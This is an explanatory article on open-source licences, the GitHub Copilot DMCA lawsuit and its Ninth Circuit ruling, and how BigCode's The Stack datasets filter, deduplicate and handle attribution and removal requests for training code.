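# BigCode, open-source licences and the GitHub Copilot lawsuit

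## Open-source licences and the Copilot lawsuit

BigCode is an open research collaboration led by the AI company Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow. It has published language models for code and training data, using a filter meant to favour permissively licensed files. It began in September 2022, during a dispute over GitHub Copilot, a paid assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. GitHub, the code-hosting site owned by Microsoft, had built Copilot with OpenAI on a language model trained on its users' public code. Much of that code carries an open-source licence, and the dispute is about what such a licence requires of a company whose model is trained on the code and then produces something very similar.

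### What the licences grant and require

Copyright protects a program as soon as somebody writes it, without registration or notice. By default, nobody else may copy the program, so an author uses an open-source licence to give everyone permission in advance, on stated terms.

The MIT licence is the usual example of a permissive licence because it is so short. Anyone who obtains a copy of the software may use, copy, modify, merge, publish, distribute, sublicense and sell it, free of charge, provided that the copyright notice and the text of the permission are "included in all copies or substantial portions of the Software". The rest of the licence disclaims any warranty. A company can put MIT-licensed code in a closed commercial product if it meets that one condition. The condition clearly applies to a copy of a whole library, but the licence does not define a "substantial portion", so it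 is less clear whether it applies when a tool suggests fifteen lines of one. Other permissive licences are similar. The BSD licences have nearly the same effect as MIT, and Apache 2.0 adds a patent grant and requires people to mark the files they have changed.

Copyleft licences keep the attribution duty and add a duty to share source code. Under the GNU General Public License (GPL), anyone who distributes a program built on GPL code must offer the whole program under the GPL, with its source. This duty applies only to distribution, so a firm that modifies a GPL program for internal use doesn't have to share its changes. The Affero GPL extends the duty to modified programs that people use over a network. Weak copyleft licences apply the duty to less code. The Mozilla Public License (MPL) covers only the licensed files and changes to them, while the Lesser GPL (LGPL) covers the library itself,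 so a closed program may still use it.

Permissive and copyleft licences differ over sharing but hardly over attribution. A dataset builder who drops every GPL file still holds millions of files whose authors asked for their notices to stay attached. Germano (2025), in a New York University law journal, calls attribution a cornerstone of the open-source ethos. A few legal texts, including Creative Commons Zero and the Unlicense, waive it.

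Code with no licence, unlike code under the Unlicense, comes with no general permission to reuse it, even when its author has made it public. GitHub's terms of service let other users view a public repository and "fork" it (copy it within the site), but give no further permission. Anyone who copies unlicensed code for another purpose needs the author's consent or an exception in copyright law.

### The complaint

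On 3 November 2022, weeks after BigCode's launch, two programmers suing as J. Doe 1 and J. Doe 2 filed a proposed class action against GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI in the federal district court for Northern California. Their lawyers were the Joseph Saveri Law Firm and Matthew Butterick, who is also a programmer. GitHub suggests 13 licences to its users, and the lawyers built the class around the 11 that require attribution, leaving out Creative Commons Zero and the Unlicense. The 11 include permissive licences such as MIT, Apache and BSD as well as the MPL, LGPL and GPL, so the case did not depend on copyleft.

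The plaintiffs objected that Copilot outputs code without the author's name, the copyright notice or the licence. In paragraphs of the complaint that HackerNoon reprinted, they said that the companies had never asked permission and could have trained Copilot to include the notices.

The plaintiffs relied on breach of contract, treating each licence as an agreement that the companies had broken, and on Section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2025), a digital-rights group that later filed a brief against the plaintiffs' reading of the law, noted that they did not claim copyright infringement. Section 1202(b) protects the author, title, copyright notice and licence terms attached to a work, together called copyright management information (CMI). It forbids intentionally removing or altering CMI, distributing CMI knowing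 that someone has altered it, and distributing works knowing that someone has removed their CMI. In each case the person must also know, or have reason to know, that the act will enable or conceal an infringement.

For plaintiffs, a claim under Section 1202 of the DMCA has several advantages over an infringement claim. Defendants can answer an infringement claim by arguing fair use, under which US law allows some uses of copyrighted work without permission, but Section 1202 has no fair-use clause of its own. The owner of a US work must normally register it before suing for infringement, which few programmers do. The DMCA also provides for damages of $2,500 to $25,000 per violation, whatever the actual loss. In the complaint, the lawyers calculated minimum damages of $9 billion by assuming that each of 1.2 million Copilot users had received one offending output, and that each output violated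 the section three times by omitting the author, the copyright notice and the licence.

That reach worried people with no stake in Copilot. Bersh (2026), in the *Stanford Law Review*, wanted courts to settle the copyright question about generative AI on its merits, and feared they would instead settle it through "a statute never meant to decide it".

### Two years in the district court

Judge Jon Tigar gave his first ruling in May 2023. Skadden's *Motion To Dismiss Ruling Provides Further Insight Into How Courts View AI* (2024) explains that the plaintiffs could seek an injunction because they had plausibly alleged a substantial risk that Copilot would reproduce their code in future. They could not yet seek damages because they had not shown any instance of it doing so. Tigar permanently dismissed the claims for civil conspiracy and declaratory relief, and dismissed others, including fraud,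 negligence and unjust enrichment, with permission to refile. He allowed the most important claims to proceed, which were for breach of the licences and for violation of the parts of Section 1202(b) that cover removing CMI and distributing works stripped of it.

The plaintiffs then added examples of Copilot output that resembled their own code, which helped their case for damages but weakened their DMCA claim. They now alleged that the output was often a verbatim copy but more often a modification with only insubstantial variations. Tigar, like a number of other district judges, read Section 1202(b) as requiring "identicality". *How A 9th Circ. Identicality Ruling Could Affect AI Cos* (Sinatra, 2024) defines this as a rule that the work lacking the CMI must be identical to the original. He dismissed the DMCA claim in January 2024 with leave to amend, and dismissed it for good in June 2024.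 Law360's *GitHub, OpenAI Get Developers' Copyright Claim Tossed* reported that he had by then accepted the defendants' point that the programmers had not produced a "single example" of Copilot copying any work identically.

Suppose a programmer publishes a twenty-line function under a header with her name and the MIT licence. If someone distributes the same twenty lines without the header, it is natural to infer that somebody removed it. If the lines are only similar, there may never have been a header to remove. Requiring identical copies keeps every such resemblance from becoming a DMCA case, but it also means that renaming one variable defeats the claim, and language models often rename variables.

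District courts disagreed about the identicality requirement, so on 27 September 2024 Tigar certified his order for immediate appeal, which lets a higher court settle a disputed legal point before the rest of a case is over. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed on 19 December to hear the appeal, according to Mealey's *9th Circuit Accepts Appeal In GitHub DMCA AI Case* (2025). The question, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Doe 1 v. Github*, was whether the provisions on removing CMI and on distributing works stripped of it impose an identicality requirement.

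The Authors Guild and associations of book and news publishers filed a brief supporting the programmers. The defendants called the identicality debate a straw man. They argued that the section requires an actual removal or alteration of CMI from an existing work, and that nobody had shown one. EFF had made the same point, expressing concern about a new right of attribution that Congress never enacted. In their *Appellants' Reply Brief* (2025), the plaintiffs' lawyers denied asking for any such right.

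Three judges heard the argument in San Francisco on 11 February 2026. The programmers urged them to reject the identicality rule. MLex reported that the judges did not indicate their view of the rule but were sceptical that the programmers had shown any injury. A finding of no injury would have ended the DMCA claim without a ruling on what the section means.

### The Ninth Circuit's ruling

The court ruled in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc.* on 16 September 2026, in an opinion by Judge Eric Miller (2026). A federal court can hear a claim only from someone who has suffered harm or faces a real prospect of it. The panel found that the programmers met this requirement because they had plausibly alleged a substantial risk of harm. Their complaint contained examples of Copilot reproducing their code "essentially verbatim", and they alleged that such copying becomes more likely as models grow.

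The plaintiffs lost on the meaning of "remove or alter". Miller started from the complaint's own description of Copilot as a model that has learned statistical patterns from billions of lines of code and responds to a prompt with the likeliest continuation. On that description, the output is a new work that never had any CMI attached. According to the opinion, someone who writes a new work and leaves out the notices "cannot be said to have 'removed' or 'altered' anything". The distribution claim also requires a removal, so it failed too. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *US District Court Decision in AI's Favor Worries Open-Source Developers*, quotes the court's refusal to turn "run-of-the-mill copyright-infringement claims into DMCA claims".

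This reading suits the verb but fits the alleged facts a little awkwardly. If a tool emits a programmer's function nearly line for line, it is a stretch to call the result a "new work", and the person who receives it is in the same position as if somebody had deleted the header. The court implied that infringement law is the remedy for such copying, but the plaintiffs had chosen not to bring an infringement claim.

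The programmers also had an "input" theory, that stripping author names and licence headers from files while preparing them for training removes CMI from existing copies of existing works. The panel declined to consider this argument because the plaintiffs had forfeited it by not raising it properly in the lower court. Vaughan-Nichols quotes the opinion's statement that the "complaint is not about training. It just isn't." Karen Sandler, who heads the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports and defends free software, told him that the decision is very easy to overread, and she seems right. Whether a developer breaks Section 1202(b) by stripping notices from its training data remains an open question in the Ninth Circuit, and another plaintiff can plead that claim.

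On the question Tigar had certified, the holding depends on whether CMI was removed, not on how closely output must match. According to the passage quoted in CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026), a plaintiff must allege that the defendants removed or altered CMI from copies of existing works, and it is not enough that "a similar or derivative work does not include the CMI". CCIA, a technology trade association that had filed a brief for the defendants, adds that similarity can still be circumstantial evidence of removal. That is hard to reconcile with a strict identicality rule, under which a merely similar work could never support a claim, so the decision does not simply adopt Tigar's test. For later plaintiffs, a claim no longer fails just because the copy is inexact, but even a claim based on an exact copy from a model may fail if nothing suggests that anyone removed a notice.

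EFF welcomed the result the same day. In *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, Mullin (2026) counted programmers among the winners, arguing that the plaintiffs' reading would have created a new source of liability for everyone. Duane O'Brien of the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, was less enthusiastic. He pointed out to Vaughan-Nichols that the court had not decided whether the companies complied with the developers' licences.

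That dispute continues. When the Ninth Circuit ruled, two contract claims remained in the district court, one for breach of the open-source licences and one accusing GitHub of selling users' code contrary to its own policies. The licence claim is much closer than the DMCA claim to what first angered programmers, but it is worth far less. No statutory minimum applies, contract damages compensate for loss, and an author who gives code away will find it hard to put a price on a missing notice. The plaintiffs have until 15 December 2026 to ask the Supreme Court to review the DMCA ruling, or longer if they sought a rehearing first.

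A day after the ruling in *Doe v. GitHub*, Anthropic cited it against music publishers who accuse the company of removing copyright management information (CMI) from song lyrics, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026).

### Whether training is fair use

The Copilot plaintiffs avoided the question of whether training a model on copyrighted work is fair use, and BigCode could not settle it by choosing its files carefully. If training is fair use, a developer needs no licence for it, and copyright law does not require the developer to follow the licence's conditions when training. If it is not, the licence is the developer's only permission, and the developer must comply with its terms. To decide whether a use is fair, courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use and whether it transforms the original, the nature of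 the work, how much the user took, and the effect on the market for the original.

Two district judges in San Francisco ruled on whether AI training was fair use within days of each other in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued over the use of their books to train the company's Claude models. Judge William Alsup held that the training was fair use and called it "exceedingly transformative". He also held that Anthropic could lawfully scan print books it had bought, but that fair use did not excuse the pirated copies it had downloaded to keep in a permanent library. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the piracy claims. Unlike the Copilot plaintiffs, whose complaint raised outputs on its first page, the authors had not alleged that Claude gave users infringing copies of their books. Alsup noted that a case about outputs would be different.

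*Kadrey v. Meta*, brought by 13 authors over Meta's Llama models, came out the same way for a narrower reason. Judge Vince Chhabria thought that training on protected works without permission would be unlawful in many circumstances, because a model can flood the market with competing text. But these authors had offered no meaningful evidence of such harm, so Meta won. His later *Order Granting Meta's Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* held that the authors' DMCA claim over the removal of CMI also failed, because Section 1202(b) requires a link to infringement and Meta's copying, as fair use, was not infringement. On that view, plaintiffs cannot use Section 1202(b) to avoid a fair-use defence, and the input theory left open in the Copilot case would face the same obstacle. Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reports that the authors have since asked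 Chhabria for permission to appeal the fair-use ruling, citing divergent decisions.

An appeals court has now upheld one of those divergent decisions. Ross Intelligence, a start-up that has since closed, trained a legal search engine on material from Thomson Reuters' legal database, Westlaw, including headnotes, the short summaries of points of law that Westlaw's editors write. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, held that this was not fair use. PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence tells the Third Circuit it will petition for rehearing* (2026) reports that Ross told the court it would ask for a rehearing by the full bench and requested until 3 November to file. The decision does not bind courts in California. The judges also said explicitly that the case was not about generative AI, but lawyers quoted in Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach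 Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* expect others to test the court's reasoning in generative AI cases almost immediately.

None of the three cases involved open-source licences, and their reasoning is hard to apply to open-source code. Books and Westlaw earn their owners money, so a judge can ask what sales or licence fees the training put at risk. An MIT-licensed library costs nothing, but its author may lose credit, users or contributors when a model reproduces the code without attribution. No US court has yet decided whether such losses weigh against fair use.

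## BigCode's case: permissive code, removal on request and source tracing

BigCode's licence policy predates the Copilot lawsuit. ServiceNow's researchers started downloading code in November 2021. ServiceNow and Hugging Face announced the project on 26 September 2022 and released The Stack, its dataset of source code, on 27 October, according to BigCode's *Milestones*. VOI's launch-day report, *ServiceNow Launches BigCode Project, Open Source Generating AI Program*, quotes a promise to restrict which repositories' files could enter the dataset. The programmers filed their complaint a week after The Stack's release.

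The offer to remove code on request also came before the suit. *SantaCoder* (Ben Allal, Li and colleagues, 2023), a report on BigCode's first language model, mentions removal requests that arrived before a 31 October cut-off. The tool for checking whether the dataset contained a particular repository followed on 15 November.

BigCode grew out of a conversation in Utrecht between Harm de Vries of ServiceNow Research and Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face. They followed the example of BigScience, an open collaboration that had published the large multilingual language model BLOOM that July. BigCode's researchers knew the legal arguments about Copilot, which were already circulating.

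### How BigCode described the dispute

The dataset came with a paper, *The Stack*, whose legal passages Kocetkov, Li and colleagues rewrote within weeks. An early draft, which includes a correction dated 27 October, presented the dispute as one about training on copyleft code. It cited Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy for the argument that a model trained on GPL programs is a modification of those programs, so its developer must release it under a copyleft licence too. It cited Matthew Butterick, who soon became one of the lawyers suing GitHub, only on the narrower problem of models that output long verbatim copies.

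On that account, leaving out copyleft code removes much of the difficulty. In the November version, however, Kocetkov and colleagues (2022) describe a broader argument that a model is a derivative work of everything in its training data, so the model and its output must comply with any licence on that data. They add that copyleft advocates such as Kuhn have made this argument "most forcefully", but that Butterick has made it for permissive licences as well. If he is right, a model trained on MIT-licensed code has the same kind of problem as one trained on GPL code, though the MIT terms are much milder. For the opposing view, both versions cite John and Daniel Rothchild, who thought that developers could probably rely on exceptions such as fair use. Kocetkov and colleagues do not choose between the two positions.

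They also changed their reason for excluding copyleft code. The draft cited the rule that derivative works must carry the same rights. The November version instead cites the copyleft community's strongly expressed concern that models and their output violate its licences. This reason is based on people's wishes, so it holds whether or not Kuhn is right about the law. The lawsuit was filed between the two versions and may have influenced the rewriting, but the November version cites only Butterick's earlier blog post. *StarCoder* (Li, Ben Allal and colleagues, 2023), the paper on BigCode's larger language model, does cite the suit.

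Both versions treat ethics as a separate question. Even if the law allows developers to train on public code, the authors wrote, it is worth discussing whether the practice fits the values of society and of researchers, and one could argue that programmers should have meaningful control over whether a training set includes their work. A programmer who chose the MIT licence in 2012, for example, was unlikely to have been thinking about language models. Leandro von Werra of Hugging Face, who led BigCode with de Vries, told VentureBeat that current open-source licences do not address "the issues of consent and intent".

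*The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023) places the project "between implicit and explicit consent". The project takes an open-source licence as a sign that the author is willing to see the work reused, and offers removal to authors who are not.

### The licence filter

To build v1 of The Stack, the researchers began with 220.92 million repository names from GH Archive, a public record of activity on GitHub. They downloaded 137.36 million of these repositories. Owners had deleted some of the others or made them private.

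The researchers then looked for each repository's licence. For 26.4 million repositories, GH Archive listed a licence that the owner had selected on GitHub's website. For the rest, the researchers ran a program that scans a repository for licence files and returns a list of likely licences, each with a confidence score. About 82% of all the repositories had no detectable licence. ServiceNow's *BigCode collaboration introduces The Stack* confirms that the researchers excluded these repositories, although BigCode later included unlicensed code in v2.

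If a repository had several licence files, the researchers took the most confident guess for each file and counted the repository as permissive only if every licence was on their permissive list. A repository with one MIT file and one GPL file therefore did not count as permissive.

The rule for individual source files was looser. Programmers constantly copy one another's code. The downloaded repositories contained 51.76 billion files but only 5.28 billion different ones, so the average file appeared about ten times. A file entered the dataset if at least one repository holding it was permissive. This keeps an MIT-licensed file that a GPL project has copied, which seems right, because copying a file does not change its author's terms. But it also admits a GPL file that somebody has wrongly copied into even one MIT-licensed repository. Kocetkov and colleagues acknowledged this risk and asked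 users to report such files.

For the 30 programming languages in the first release, the filter reduced 29.6 terabytes of code to 3.1, and 1.63 billion files to 317 million. By volume, the filter kept about half of the Rust code but little more than 1% of the SQL. The first list of permissive licences had 18 entries, including three weak copyleft licences that the researchers had mislabelled. For v1.1, released on 1 December 2022, they removed those three and adopted the Blue Oak Council's classification, which brought the list to 193 licences.

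One of BigCode's stated reasons for choosing these licences does not match the list. According to the Governance Card, the project could not guarantee that a model's users would credit the right authors, so it "chose to only keep licenses without an attribution clause". Yet the list includes MIT, BSD and Apache 2.0, which all require users to keep notices, and even a licence named BSD-3-Clause-Attribution. BigCode had correctly identified a technical problem, but its filter did not avoid it. Excluding every licence with an attribution clause would have left very little code. Among the repositories assigned to the six most common permissive licences, less than 4% use the two that waive attribution, the Unlicense and Creative Commons Zero.

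### What the filter cost

Training only on permissively licensed code made BigCode's models worse, though they still matched a comparable OpenAI model. In 2022 Kocetkov and colleagues trained models with 350 million parameters on different selections of Python code and tested them on HumanEval, a set of 164 short problems. Each problem describes a function for the model to write, and automated tests check whether it works. The measure, pass@100, is the share of problems for which at least one of 100 attempts passes.

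| Python training data | Without near-deduplication | With near-deduplication | Near-deduplicated, test problems removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All licences | 36.7% | 44.0% | 45.5% |
| Permissive licences only | 27.2% | 37.0% | 36.0% |

Near-deduplication means finding files that are almost identical and keeping only one. The researchers treated two files as near-duplicates if the words they shared made up more than 85% of the distinct words across both, and removed 38.6% of the permissive files. This raised the permissive model's score by almost ten points to 37.0%, compared with 36.3% for Codex, OpenAI's model of similar size. The gain was larger than the loss caused by the licence filter, but near-deduplication also helped the model trained on all licences, which still scored seven points higher than the permissive model.

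The gap widened to 9.5 points when the researchers removed training files that contained HumanEval problems. It could come from a shortage of permissive code as easily as from any difference in quality, because the permissive Python code took up only about a quarter as much space as the full collection. Every model processed the same amount of text in training, so the permissive model must have gone over the same files more often.

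In May 2023, BigCode released StarCoder, a model with 15.5 billion parameters. Its training code came from v1.2 of The Stack. Li and colleagues found that it matched or beat code-cushman-001, a closed OpenAI model that may have powered Copilot, according to an outside analysis cited in the Governance Card. This was good evidence that a developer could build a competitive coding model at the time without copyleft or unlicensed code. These models are far weaker than current ones, and the results don't show how much the same filter would weaken a leading developer's model now.

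### Finding and removing code

Programmers can look for their repositories with a search tool named "Am I in The Stack". At first, anyone who wanted their code removed had to fill in a form with a GitHub username and email address, then open a request in a private BigCode repository to prove they owned the account. BigCode checked these requests by hand. It simplified the process with v1.2 in March 2023. The search tool now offers a link for sending a request through GitHub in two clicks, and BigCode can confirm the username automatically. According to BigCode's *Datasets*, owners can ask to remove some or all of their repositories, as well as their discussion threads and records of changes.

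Removal takes effect in the next version of the dataset, and BigCode planned to publish an update every three months. It stores each valid request to keep the code out of later versions. If BigCode could no longer maintain The Stack, it planned to stop distributing the dataset in its current form and restrict the terms of use further, including for training new language models.

The owner of a repository decides whether to request its removal, on behalf of everyone who has contributed to it. BigCode took this rule from GitHub. It makes requests easy to verify, but gives no say to a programmer who contributed to somebody else's project. Kocetkov and colleagues hoped to extend removal to individual files and contributions. Copies are harder to deal with, because a permissive licence lets anyone put a file in another repository. Li and colleagues concede that such copies are difficult to eliminate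 when the author opts out. The filter admits a file if it appears in at least one permissively licensed repository, so the file can stay in the dataset after its author's repository has been removed.

The obvious reason for not asking permission first is the number of people involved. Li and colleagues, writing about personal data, say explicit consent is difficult to obtain from so many people. BigCode did ask a small group for their views, through interviews and workshops with 50 participants in early 2023. Most felt neutral or positive about model developers training on their permissively licensed code, and none of the interviewees wanted to opt out.

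This is weak evidence about programmers in general. BigCode found its participants at two public workshops and through organisations such as The Alan Turing Institute, where one of the Governance Card's authors worked. The participants included research scientists and community managers as well as software engineers. A recurring complaint among people who had requested removal was that BigCode should have used an opt-in system.

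### Terms of use

Anyone who downloads The Stack must accept its terms of use, which ScanCode LicenseDB, a catalogue of licence texts, reproduces in full as *HuggingFace The Stack TOS 2023-07*. Users must follow the original licence of any code they use, including any attribution clause. They must update their copy when BigCode names a new usable version, so that it reflects any removals. They must also impose these terms on anyone they share the dataset with. Presumably because of this last condition, ScanCode classifies the terms as "Copyleft Limited", although BigCode designed the dataset to avoid copyleft.

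BigCode helps users meet the attribution duty by keeping notices in the source files and recording where each file came from. That works well enough for someone who copies a file from the dataset into a program. It is much less clear what a developer should do after training a model on millions of files, and the terms contain no guidance on this.

The duty to update depends largely on users' good faith. They had downloaded The Stack 50,200 times by 3 May 2023, and the terms give BigCode no means of checking whether they have deleted old copies. A new version of the dataset also doesn't change models already trained on an old one. In discussing personal data, Hughes and colleagues admit that removing specific information from a trained model is still an open technical problem.

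### Matching output to its source

A model trained on permissive code can still reproduce somebody's function without the notice its licence requires. To help users find where such code came from, BigCode released a search tool with SantaCoder in December 2022 and two tools with StarCoder. Both StarCoder tools also work inside a demonstration extension for the code editor VS Code.

The faster of the StarCoder tools checks whether a piece of output probably occurs in the training data. To build it, Li and colleagues took 50-character strings from that data, used a set of mathematical functions to convert each string into several positions in a long row of bits, and switched on the bits at those positions. When a user submits new code, the tool calculates the positions for its strings in the same way. If any of a string's bits is off, the string was not among those taken from the training data.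 If all of them are on, it probably was, although other strings may have switched on the same bits. This structure, called a Bloom filter, takes up 26 gigabytes, about 3% of the size of the training data.

A match does not identify the source, so the user then searches an index of the training files. The search ranks files by how many fragments they share with the output, giving rare fragments more weight, so the user can find the matching file and its repository. The index also records the file's licence, so the user can check its requirements and add the missing notice.

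These tools are best at catching long, exact copies. The fast check needs a match of a minimum length, so it misses short snippets, and renaming a variable that appears on nearly every line could defeat it. The search index can still find an edited copy, but the user has to judge whether the resemblance matters. Neither tool distinguishes common boilerplate from code that copyright protects, and neither can find code outside StarCoder's training set.

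The search may also lead users to credit someone who merely copied the code. Near-deduplication keeps one file from a group of similar ones, and nothing in the published procedure favours the earliest. The Copilot plaintiffs said that the companies could have trained their model to include notices, but BigCode, too, left attribution to a separate step that users can skip.

BigCode released StarCoder under OpenRAIL-M, a "responsible AI" licence that allows royalty-free use and sharing but forbids certain harmful uses, such as generating malware. Anyone who passes on the model or a modified version must include similar restrictions and documentation of at least the same quality. ServiceNow (2023) contrasted this with traditional open-source software, which has no restrictions on use. The model has tighter rules on use than most of the code that went into it, but these restrictions don't ensure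 credit for the programmers who wrote that code.

### The argument for open data

BigCode makes its strongest case when it compares The Stack with closed training sets. For Codex, OpenAI collected 179 gigabytes of Python files from 54 million public repositories and, as Kocetkov and colleagues point out, released neither the files nor information about their licences. A programmer cannot check whether her code is among them or which licence OpenAI thought it had. With The Stack she can check both and ask for a correction.

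The mislabelled weak copyleft licences are a good example. After somebody told the researchers about the mistake, they added a correction to the paper, dated the day of the release, and five weeks later they published a version of the dataset without those files. If a company had made the same mistake in a private dataset, nobody outside the company could have noticed it. Outsiders can check the files that BigCode's filter let in, but not the ones it kept out, because only the project's stewards can see the raw 102-terabyte collection.

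Openness also exposes BigCode to a legal risk that closed developers avoid. Ben Allal and colleagues attribute the secrecy around other coding models partly to their commercial value and partly to legal uncertainty about distributing training data and models. While a company with a private dataset copies code for its own use, BigCode gives copies of other people's files to anyone who accepts its terms, and a ruling that training is fair use would not necessarily cover that distribution. Permissive licences allow redistribution as long as the notices stay attached, so an open project needs a licence filter more than a closed one does.

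## The critics' case: permissive licences set conditions

Some critics say BigCode's licence filter has not solved the problem, because the project doesn't keep the notices the licences require attached to the code. Some also object that nobody asked them before using their code, whatever the licence allows. The same people often make both complaints, but a dataset could carry every notice and still include code from authors who never wanted it there.

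### Attribution

Matthew Butterick made the attribution argument against Copilot in June 2022, a few months before he helped to sue GitHub. In *This copilot is stupid and wants to kill me*, he wrote that he releases his own software under a licence, usually MIT, that "sets the conditions" for using it, and that he follows other people's conditions in return. He cannot put GPL code into an MIT-licensed project, for example, because he would be passing on permissions he never had. He thought Copilot separated code from its licence and left users to check for violations without the information they would need.

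He thought developers might be able to fix this by keeping the licence attached to each piece of code as it passes through the model. A user could then see where every part of a suggestion came from, or ask for a function based only on MIT-licensed sources. BigCode's search tools do a little of this, but only after the model has produced the code.

The free-software developer Drew DeVault similarly wrote in *GitHub Copilot and open source laundering* that free software "is not an unqualified gift" and that even the most liberal licences impose requirements such as attribution.

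Both men were writing about Copilot, but *Legal issue(s)*, a complaint on the Hugging Face page for The Stack v2, applies the argument to BigCode. It argues that a permissive licence grants rights only to people who follow its terms. BigCode tells users to comply with the original licences, but the critic replies that the publishers "cannot delegate responsibility for following the terms of a license to others" while ignoring those terms themselves. This seems right, because anyone who hands out copies of MIT-licensed software has to include the notice, not just tell the recipient to find it. But the complaint fits v2 less well than v3. The earlier version listed only file identifiers, and users fetched the text from Software Heritage, a non-profit archive of source code, whereas v3 contains the text of the files.

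The Software Freedom Conservancy has asked for more than attribution. In *On the filing of the Class Action Law Suit over GitHub's Copilot* (2022), the charity accused GitHub of an "unprecedented license violation" and rejected its fair-use defence. But it was mainly concerned with copyleft and took no position on the legal claims. It warned that a victory for the plaintiffs could hurt free software if the remedies failed to change GitHub's behaviour.

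Two years later, a committee that the charity had convened described its ideal programming assistant. According to Software Freedom Conservancy's *SFC Announces Aspirational Statement on LLM-backed generative AI for Programming* (2024), the developers would identify all the training data and use only data publicly available under a free-software licence. The assistant would help users add any licence notices that its output needs. The Stack comes closer to this ideal than a secret dataset does, but v2 and v3 contain unlicensed code, which would rule them out. The committee also wanted people to use the assistant only to write free software, which goes well beyond enforcing permissive licences.

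### Consent

In *Opt-out form*, a thread on The Stack's discussion page, somebody posted a link to BigCode's removal form, and another user soon replied that the dataset "should have been opt-in in the first place". A Hugging Face representative posting as "clem" defended the project as a practical middle ground. He wrote that it had enough data to train good models and was more open and consensual than the usual practice of secretly scraping GitHub. The critic answered, "I never gave permission for this." When clem asked whether secret training would be better, the critic called that a false dichotomy, because BigCode could have asked for permission.

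The critic has the stronger argument about the word "consensual". A chance to object is valuable, but an author who has never heard of The Stack has not agreed to anything by not objecting. The comparison with secret scraping shows that BigCode treats authors better than some companies do, not that they consented. Clem did say that an opt-in dataset would be great, and offered to help anyone willing to lead the work.

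A later commenter in the same thread, putting the objection more carefully, accepted that the Apache 2.0 licence is "effectively consent so far as copyright goes", because it explicitly grants a copyright licence. But the standard for research on people is informed consent, which means that participants understand the likely consequences of taking part. The commenter pointed out that Apache 2.0 is about 20 years old and predates modern deep learning, so nobody could have learned from its text what they were agreeing to.

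This argument is somewhat weaker for newer code. A programmer who chose the MIT licence in 2025 had probably used a language model. The Stack v3 contains both old and new code, with no distinction between them.

### Publishing the files

Soon after the Copilot suit began, Roy Kaufman of the Copyright Clearance Center, which sells licences for mining journal articles, raised a related problem with Creative Commons licences that require credit. Writing in The Scholarly Kitchen, a publishing blog, he asked whether the credit must stay in a dataset at every stage, and whether the result needs it too, even if it draws on hundreds of thousands of works and reproduces none of them. For code, the answer probably depends on whether someone is publishing a dataset, training a model or using the model's output.

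The attribution objection is strongest against publishing a dataset, because the publisher gives other people copies of the files, and the MIT licence's condition applies to copies and "substantial portions" of the software. The Stack v3 groups files by repository and often includes much of a project, so it would be hard to argue that the portions are not substantial.

The Copilot ruling doesn't help a dataset's publisher much. Miller described attribution as one of the most common conditions in open-source licences, but rejected the DMCA claim because Copilot, as the programmers described it, writes new works that never carried a notice. A dataset consists of copies of existing works, so if the publisher deletes an author's name from one, the author can point to a removal. She would still have to prove the intent and knowledge that Section 1202(b) requires, which would be difficult if the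 publisher deleted names to protect people's privacy. She could also sue for infringement, arguing that the publisher broke a condition on which its permission depended, and the publisher would then probably argue fair use.

### One file in The Stack v3

Hugging Face's code team released The Stack v3 in 2026 as the successor to BigCode's earlier versions. The training set contains 15.9 terabytes of code from 173 million repositories. To see what happens to a copyright notice, suppose Ana Ruiz publishes a small library on GitHub. It includes a source file, dates.py, and a separate LICENSE file with the MIT text and the line "Copyright (c) 2019 Ana Ruiz". Her repository has 12 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like. A stranger copies dates.py into his own application, changes a few lines and leaves out her licence. His repository has 900 stars and an MIT licence in his own name.

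Hugging Face says its crawler downloaded one snapshot of each repository, finishing on 7 August 2025. A program called ScanCode then looked for licences in files with names such as LICENSE, COPYING or README. A licence in a repository's top folder covers everything in the repository, so both copies of dates.py get the label "MIT". The label is correct, but it leaves out the year and the name, which are the only parts of the MIT text that normally differ between projects and the only parts that credit anyone.

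The pipeline then removes near-duplicates. It groups files that share at least 70% of their distinct five-word sequences and keeps one file from each group for the training set. It chooses the file whose repository has the most stars, breaking ties first by the most forks, then by a permissive licence, and then by the oldest repository. It therefore keeps the stranger's copy and removes Ruiz's. Even a conscientious user who looks up the source will find the stranger's repository and credit him.

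Preferring the oldest repository is better for original authors than the rule in v2. *Name of the Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes breaking ties by the latest commit date, which could favour a recent copy. Ties are probably common among the many repositories with no stars or forks, but preferring the oldest does not help Ruiz, whose copier is more popular. If the copier had published his application with no licence, his copy would still have been chosen because it had more stars. The dataset would then label the file as having no licence, and a user would have no sign that the MIT condition applied.

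Ruiz's LICENSE file is very unlikely to survive either. Two versions of the roughly 170-word MIT text that differ only in the year and a two-word name share about 159 of their 173 distinct five-word sequences, or 92%, so the pipeline should treat MIT licences from thousands of projects as near-duplicates and keep one. A later filter would probably remove that one too. Lozhkov and colleagues kept plain-text files only if they had certain names, such as "readme", "notes" or "todo", or had "requirement" in the filename. Hugging Face reused their filters with minor adjustments and mentions no exception for licence files. A credit line in a README is more likely to survive.

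If the notice were at the top of dates.py, it would stay with the code, but another filter could remove Ruiz's name from it. A model called StarPII scans the training files for personal information and replaces the names and email addresses it detects with placeholders. The header might then read "Copyright (c) 2019" followed by a placeholder.

BigCode's researchers had anticipated this problem. When preparing data for StarPII, they asked annotators to mark names in licence headers separately, because authors usually put them there voluntarily for credit and may not need them hidden. But the model was poor at telling these names from others, so the researchers dropped the distinction, and v2 and v3 used the same model. In the annotated sample of 12,000 files, more than half of the names (3,105 of 5,900) were in licence headers. The researchers had selected many of the files because they seemed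 likely to contain personal or secret data, so the proportion may differ in ordinary code.

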